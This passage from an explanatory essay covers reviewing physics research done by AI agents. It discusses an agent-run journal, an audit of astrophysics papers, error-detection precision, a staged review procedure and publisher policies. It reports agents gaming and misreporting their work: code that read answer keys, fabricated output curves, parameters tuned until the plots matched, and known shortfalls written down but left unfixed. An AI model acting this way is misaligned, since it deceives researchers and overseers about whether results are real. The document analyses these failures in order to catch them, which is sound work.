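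One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Referees who saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. If half of all drafts are broken, an objection from such a referee raises the probability that a draft is broken from 50% to only $11/21$, or 52%. The sample is small, and more expensive reviews might be more accurate.

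The agent that edited the journal had more success checking code. It read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious mismatch between the code and the paper's claims in each. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found leaked answers. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% without them, and the agent withdrew the paper.

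A guest editor went further and turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts, then ran them on the stored data:

| Referee's rating | Criticisms tested | Overturned the paper's main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

About half of the major criticisms were therefore less serious than the referees thought, and a fifth of the minor ones were more serious. An editor who tested only the major criticisms would have missed 24 of the 101 that mattered. These figures don't give a detection rate, though, because the scripts tested only errors that a referee had already suspected.

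The same approach could settle some of the doubts about the collider measurements described earlier. For example, running a simulation with and without the decay products of neutral kaons and Λ particles would show whether these decay products can explain the high Lund jet plane result.

The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files, or about 2,000 numbers per study. Recording these links during the work avoids much of the guesswork that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had to automate. Auditing agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every one they tested. But this check cannot detect a fault in the program that produced the files, and a new test can still overturn a finding that was reproduced.

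The agents were weakest at interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. A physicist would make the same mistake by measuring $3\pm4$ extra events and concluding that a new particle does not exist, when the data are still compatible with nine extra events. Many agents also ran on the same families of models and, like JFC's reviewers, tended to miss the same errors.

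Most of these studies were machine-learning experiments on fairly small language models, so another agent could rerun them with little compute. A large lattice simulation may need months on a supercomputer, and few reviewers could repeat it. The faults were also different. Leaked answers are common in machine learning and often visible in the code, but rerunning a calculation that uses a wrong formula, like Claude's for the C-parameter, gives the same wrong answer.

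### An audit that listed 872 errors in astrophysics

Automated checkers can also report errors in papers that are correct. In November 2026, Casey Handmer, an entrepreneur trained in physics, announced that an audit with Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. He described an index of about 150,000 papers, an audit of 50,000 and more thorough checks on thousands. He said most of the errors were still uncorrected.

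*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines the project website's description of the audit. The audit screened 50,269 papers for problems such as copied text, chatbot residue, retractions and leftover notes, and found very little. The 872 major errors came from a detailed check of only 659 papers, starting with the 200 most cited. That averages 1.3 major errors per paper, in work that many specialists have read and built on. Some famous papers do contain mistakes, but a rate that high suggests that the checker raised false alarms or used a loose definition of "major".

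Durrett is a computer scientist, so he asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to read a few entries. The first concerned a 2015 paper on simulated galaxies. More massive galaxies contain a larger share of elements heavier than helium, and the paper reported that its simulations matched the observed relation across cosmic time. Astronomers infer these shares from the light of glowing gas, using calibrations that can disagree. The audit's objection was that the match depended on mixing calibrations.

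Torrey thought the paper's claim of a match was perhaps generous but had evidence behind it, and he did not count it as an error. He found the audit's proposed correction barely readable and said it relied too heavily on one calibration. Specialists avoid doing this because each calibration has known uncertainties. Torrey had co-written one of the studies that the audit listed as criticising the paper's claim, so he was not simply defending the paper.

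This dispute is about judgement, so running code would not settle it. Code could help with the fourth entry, which says that a popular method for simulating supernovae does not conserve momentum exactly, despite published claims that it does, because it boosts the momentum given to each neighbouring region separately. If two regions on opposite sides receive $+10$ and $-10$ units, the total is zero. Boosting them by factors of 1.5 and 1.2 gives $+15$ and $-12$, so the total becomes $+3$. An auditor could run the published code and report the total momentum, giving specialists a definite result to check.

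Durrett concludes that many of the listed errors are the AI's own mistakes and that people are now spending time correcting them. But his reply discusses only a few of the 872 entries, so it cannot show what fraction of the entries are false.

### How many flagged errors are real

The fraction of flags that are real is the checker's precision. It depends on the papers as well as on the checker:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{e\,r}{e\,r+(1-e)\,f}$$

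Here $e$ is the share of claims that are wrong, $r$ is the share of wrong claims that the checker flags, and $f$ is the share of correct claims that it flags.

If 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, a checker that catches 90% of errors flags 45 of them. If it also flags 10% of the 950 correct claims, it adds 95 false alarms, so only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, mark real errors. The table shows this percentage, called precision, in other situations for a checker with the same 90% detection rate.

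| Share of claims that are wrong | Precision if it flags 2% of correct claims | Precision if it flags 10% of correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 8% |
| 5% | 70% | 32% |
| 20% | 92% | 69% |
| 50% | 98% | 90% |

The same checker can therefore be very useful on an agent's first draft, where errors are common, even though most of the errors it reports in well-tested papers are false alarms. Precision measured on one kind of paper doesn't carry over to another.

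For example, experts examined 316 mistakes that a GPT-5 checker had flagged in published AI papers and confirmed 83.2% of them, according to *To Err Is Human* (2025). At the same precision, about 725 of the 872 errors flagged in the astrophysics audit would be real. If errors were a fifth as common in the astrophysics papers and the checker behaved the same way, precision would drop to about 50%, and only about 435 would be real. The audit used a newer model and different instructions, so neither figure is an estimate of how many of its flagged errors are real.

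In other studies, the reliability of AI checks varies widely. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, had AI check a few dozen mathematics papers. It flagged mistakes in five, including one of his own, and he confirmed all five, though so small a sample is still compatible with a precision as low as 55%. Ansari and colleagues examined rejections by automatic graders and found that a physics error by the model being graded explained only about 5% of them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions an agent that tried to reproduce calculations from 111 computational-physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths. Some of the failures may be the agent's, so this figure is not an error rate for the papers.

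AI checkers are getting much better at finding errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested them on economics papers with a single known error. The share detected rose from about 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Detection was worse when a paper contained several errors, which is probably normal for a long agent-written analysis. The detection rate also doesn't count false alarms, so a checker that flagged every sentence would score 100%. The checkers' confidence scores were too unreliable for deciding which papers a person could safely skip.

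Each false alarm takes up a specialist's time. Checking all 872 entries at two hours each would take about 1,740 hours, or roughly a working year. False alarms can also do damage if an agent acts on them, as when models in Song and colleagues' study changed correct simulation inputs to match a mistaken summary.

The developer of an audit can reduce this burden before publication. When a criticism includes a numerical prediction, an agent can write and run a script to test it, as the guest editor did. Specialists could check a random sample of the rest. Checking 100 of the 872 entries would take them about 200 hours at the same rate, and they could then estimate the audit's precision to within about ten percentage points.

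## Which check catches which error

A reviewer has limited time and must choose which checks to run. A check can only catch an error that changes its result. In the cases so far, many of the checks that missed an error would have given the same result without it.

| Kind of error | Case | Checks that missed it | What caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding slip | LQCDMaster: four wrong baryon programs | Static checks and a test run | Number-by-number comparison with expert code |
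| Coding slip | Simulation of a stretchy material: a wrong derivative | An exact solution for uniform stretching | A second agent's test, which shifted the whole boundary |
| Sign or convention | C-parameter paper: a stray $\ln4\pi$ | Agreement among three language models | An expert who knew the convention |
| Wrong formula | C-parameter paper: jet functions that ignored direction | A match with a trusted simulation | The same expert, after hours of work |
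| Wrong formula | Tritium model: a missing term, copied from the source paper | Automated tests | Critical review by people and further testing |
| Unsupported assumption | PhysMaster: an imposed formula for the dependence on distance | Agreement with the earlier lattice result | No test, but the authors acknowledged it |
| Understated uncertainty | PhysMaster's first run: systematic errors probably left out | Agreement within errors | Comparing the size of the error bars with the experts' |
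| Tuning to the expected answer | C-parameter draft: parameters changed until the plots agreed | The plots | An expert's close reading |
| Tuning to the expected answer (possible) | JFC: Higgs result revised from 0.34 to 1.20 after unblinding | Automatic red flags and agreement with CMS | The record of the first fit |
| Fabricated output | PRBench: curves drawn from typed-in constants | A complete set of output files | Hidden expert results and a look at the code |

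Agreement with a published value appears only among the checks that missed errors. In both PhysMaster rows and the JFC row, flawed results passed because the error bars were too wide, or the analyses too similar, to expose them. The comparisons that caught errors used exact numbers or results that the agent could not see.

### Why the cases are hard to compare

| Case | Reference result | Could the agent see it? | What people fixed beforehand | Who checked |
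|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQCDMaster | Expert code for 70 tasks | Apparently not | The quantities to measure and the contraction tool | The developers |
| PhysMaster | An earlier lattice result | Yes, in its library | The theory, the renormalisation and the formulas | The agent, then the developers |
| LaMET-Agent | Four published curves | They were public | Nearly every choice | The developers |
| JFC | Nine published values, but none for the Lund jet plane | They were public | The goal and the data, plus detailed advice for the Higgs analysis | Reviewer agents, then people |
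| Thrust | ALEPH's published curve | Yes | Little, but each stage needed approval | Physicists |
| C-parameter | Two known coefficients and a simulation | Yes | The problem and the standard method | One expert and three models |
| PRBench | Experts' code and results | It saw only the published paper | The method, as the paper describes it | A grading agent with the experts' files |
| Into the Unknown | None | Not applicable | The question and the conditions for success | A language model with the code and logs |

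A case with few reported errors may simply have had weaker checks. The C-parameter project looks unusually error-prone partly because its supervisor, who could have done the calculation himself, read the work closely. Tan and colleagues describe no comparable reading of PhysMaster's code, so the lack of reported bugs is weak evidence that the code had none.

How much people fix in advance affects which errors are possible. With LaMET-Agent, for example, arithmetic slips can come only from the fixed code. JFC's agents chose their own methods, and their worst errors concerned those choices. Moreno and colleagues list a contaminated background template, a defective covariance matrix (the table of how errors in different bins vary together) and a bias from too crude a theory calculation for the strong coupling.

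JFC's agents had flagged most of these problems in their own reports without fixing them. Moreno and colleagues call this the most characteristic feature of how the agents worked. Similarly, in 34 of the 64 logs Lee and colleagues inspected, an agent recognised that it had not met a requirement, then wrote down the shortfall or carried on with a weaker solution. A reviewer should therefore begin with the agent's list of limitations, which takes a few minutes to read.

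### A review procedure, cheapest check first

The steps below are ordered by how much of a specialist's time each usually takes. If a paper fails a step, it should go back to the authors before anyone starts the next one. After each correction, the reviewer repeats the earlier steps. The authors should report how many attempts they made before the paper passed.

1. Rerun the analysis from the raw inputs. The authors supply the data, code, software versions and random seeds, along with one command that runs everything. They also supply a dated plan, so that the reviewer can see whether any runs are missing. The reviewer deletes the old outputs and runs the finished program, not the agent, which might make different choices the second time.

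A rerun exposes missing files and results left over from older code, but it would reproduce PRBench's typed-in curves exactly. The reviewer should also change an input, for example by removing half the events, and check that the figures change. If the raw calculation took months on a supercomputer, the reviewer can rerun the analysis from the stored correlators and recompute only one configuration from scratch.

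2. Trace the reported numbers to files. The authors supply a list that links each number to a file, an entry and a run. This is easiest if a script inserts the numbers into the paper. The reviewer checks that each entry describes the right quantity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a standard deviation presented as an error, one run's result presented as an average over three, and a reported "overhead" of 1.57 that matched only a line recording a time of 1.57 seconds.

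A reviewer who can't check every number should check a random sample, not just the headline results. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, the official judge examined only about two or three traceability criteria per paper, and Claude Opus 5.5 did well on them. But their program could confirm the source of only 14% of that model's numbers, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra. They suspect that Opus 5.5 reported its headline numbers correctly and was less careful with the rest. If 60 randomly chosen numbers all trace correctly, the share of all numbers that don't is probably below 5%.

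3. Test limits and symmetries. The authors supply a list of special cases with known answers, a script for each, and an example of an error that would make each test fail. One such case is the quark count for the proton's vector current.

The reviewer then deliberately breaks the program, perhaps by deleting a term, and checks that the test fails. This would probably have exposed JFC's faulty goodness-of-fit test. A program can pass these tests and still have errors, such as a wrong overall factor.

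4. Run a closure test with a hidden truth. The authors supply a frozen program that can analyse new data without the agent. The reviewer makes artificial data sets with true values that only the reviewer knows, preferably using a different formula from the one the program fits. For a simulation, a manufactured solution does the same job.

The test checks the error bars as well as the answer. With 20 artificial data sets, correct one-standard-deviation error bars should contain the true value about 14 times, while error bars half that size would contain it only about 8 times. The test misses any fault that the artificial data share with the analysis.

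5. Vary the assumptions. The authors supply a list of the choices behind the result, a way to change each one without rewriting code, and the results of every variation they tried, including the ones they rejected. The reviewer adds at least one reasonable alternative that the authors did not try.

For PhysMaster, that would be a different formula for the dependence on distance. An expert has to decide which alternatives are reasonable, because some variations change the question, as removing neutral particles did in the thrust analysis.

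6. Rewrite the step on which most depends. This is usually the step that moved the result most when the reviewer varied it, or one that no earlier test touched. Someone else writes it again from the statement of the problem, without looking at the original code, and compares the two versions on identical inputs. The authors supply their conventions and the intermediate values for one small example.

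Shrimal and Padmanath's public repository contains the independent programs they used to test ConCorD and a script that generates random inputs of any size. Anyone can repeat the comparison without the original lattice data, because two correct programs must agree on random inputs too.

7. Re-derive the result in full, but only where no external check exists. The authors supply the complete derivation with every convention stated, and a specialist works through the problem without relying on it. The higher-order terms in the C-parameter calculation are a good candidate, since the simulation does not calculate them.

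A new result does not always need this step. For example, older LEP counts of charged particles provide an external check on part of the Lund jet plane analysis.

The first six steps could probably have exposed every error in the first table. Even the wrong jet function breaks the limit of 3/4 on C for particles in one plane. But this looks easier in hindsight than it was, because someone had to think of testing that limit. Steps 3 and 5 in particular depend on a reviewer who knows the field.

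### Measuring a review with planted errors

A reviewer who finds six errors and reports that the rest looks fine may have found nearly all of them or only a small fraction. Someone outside the review can estimate which by inserting errors into a copy of the analysis, keeping the list secret, and counting how many the reviewer finds.

Suppose the reviewer catches 17 of 20 planted errors, a rate of 85%, and also finds six genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, those six are about 85% of the total. The total is then about $6/0.85\approx7.1$, so about one genuine error remains. In general, if the reviewer catches a share $r$ of the planted errors and finds $g$ genuine ones,

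$$\text{genuine errors remaining}\approx g\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

The human reviewers mentioned earlier caught about three in ten planted errors. At that rate, finding six genuine errors would mean that about 14 remained.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. Catching 17 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from 62% to 97%, or an estimated 3.7 to 0.2 remaining errors. Even if the rate is exactly 85%, the number of genuine errors the reviewer finds varies by chance, with roughly a one-in-three chance that none remain and a real chance that two or more do.

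The mix of planted errors also affects the estimate. Suppose ten of the 20 are coding slips, all of which the reviewer catches, and ten are wrong conventions, of which the reviewer catches seven. If two of the six genuine errors are coding slips and four are wrong conventions, the estimate becomes $4\times0.3/0.7\approx1.7$ remaining errors, all of them wrong conventions. The planted errors should therefore include every kind in the first table, with enough of each to estimate a separate catch rate.

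Some changes planted as errors don't affect the result. Song and colleagues altered the physics in MOOSE input files to test their verifier, and they also solved the equations for a sample. The alteration left the solution unchanged in 5 of 80 comparable cases. Whoever plants the errors should check that each one changes the result.

The altered copy should also include harmless changes, to measure false alarms. Song and colleagues tried a cruder method that compares the objects and settings in two files. It flagged 742 of the 962 harmless rewrites that their verifier had accepted.

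The weakest assumption is that genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones. The number checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built wrongly accepted only 1.3% of planted errors, which were slightly altered values. In a hand-labelled sample, it accepted 7 of 53 genuinely unsupported numbers (13%). Accepted numbers were over-represented in that sample, and correcting for this lowers the rate to about 4%, still three times the rate for planted errors.

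This is because the planted errors were wrong digits, while most of the genuine errors were real values in the wrong place. If the reviewer in the worked example finds genuine errors only half as often as planted ones, about eight errors remain instead of one. Planting errors that agents have made, such as those in the first table, should reduce this problem.

### What journals, arXiv and collaborations require

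By late 2026, the main physics publishers had announced rules on disclosure and responsibility, but those rules did not include most of these checks.

The American Physical Society (2024) requires each paper in its *Physical Review* journals to state where readers can find the data needed to support or replicate its claims. The rule took effect in September 2024 for *Physical Review D*, which covers particle physics, and by the end of that year for the remaining journals. A data statement helps with the first step of the procedure but doesn't show that anyone has rerun the analysis.

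The society later updated its policy to let authors use AI for data analysis and scientific reasoning, among other tasks, according to Knowledgespeak's *American Physical Society updates AI Policy for APS journals*. Authors must disclose the tool's name and version, what it did and the instructions they gave it. For an agent, those instructions can be very long. The C-parameter project used 36 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), according to Schwartz's *Vibe physics* (2026). A complete log would therefore be more useful to a reviewer than a paragraph of description.

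AIP Publishing, another major physics publisher, tells authors to verify that an AI tool's output is scientifically sound, but leaves the choice of method to them. It also warns that AI-assisted analysis may be harder to reproduce, because the same steps and prompts can give different results.

The preprint server arXiv, where most physicists post their papers before peer review, has the toughest penalty, a one-year ban. According to its statement, quoted by 404 Media, authors are responsible for any errors in AI output they include, and they face the ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check that output. Examples of such evidence are invented references, leftover chatbot comments, and a table with a note to fill in the real numbers.

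Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year ends. In some cases arXiv will then accept only peer-reviewed work from them, typically for three submissions, its scientific director Steinn Sigurðsson told CERN Courier (2026). arXiv uses a detection algorithm and also acts on readers' complaints.

This rule deters the most obvious carelessness, but hardly any of the errors in the first table would leave such a trace in the manuscript. A paper with a wrong jet function would pass if its references were real and it had no leftover comments.

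Responsibility is harder to assign in large collaborations. arXiv normally holds all co-authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be listed, but it would not suspend an entire team of thousands. Sigurðsson said arXiv would rely on the collaboration to identify and discipline the member who posted the paper without clearance, and might also suspend that person.

CERN's general principles for AI cover data analysis and simulation. They require its personnel and anyone who uses its computing facilities to document when and how they use AI and to take responsibility for the results. ATLAS and CMS may have stricter rules, but outsiders can't easily tell because, as Moreno and colleagues point out, collaborations do not make their internal review processes public.

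None of these policies, as announced, requires a closure test, a rewritten step or a re-derivation for work by agents. Moreno and colleagues want collaborations to write explicit protocols for such work. They suggest the protocols could include mandatory independent re-implementation of key results and automatic regression tests against trusted outputs, which would make parts of the procedure above compulsory.
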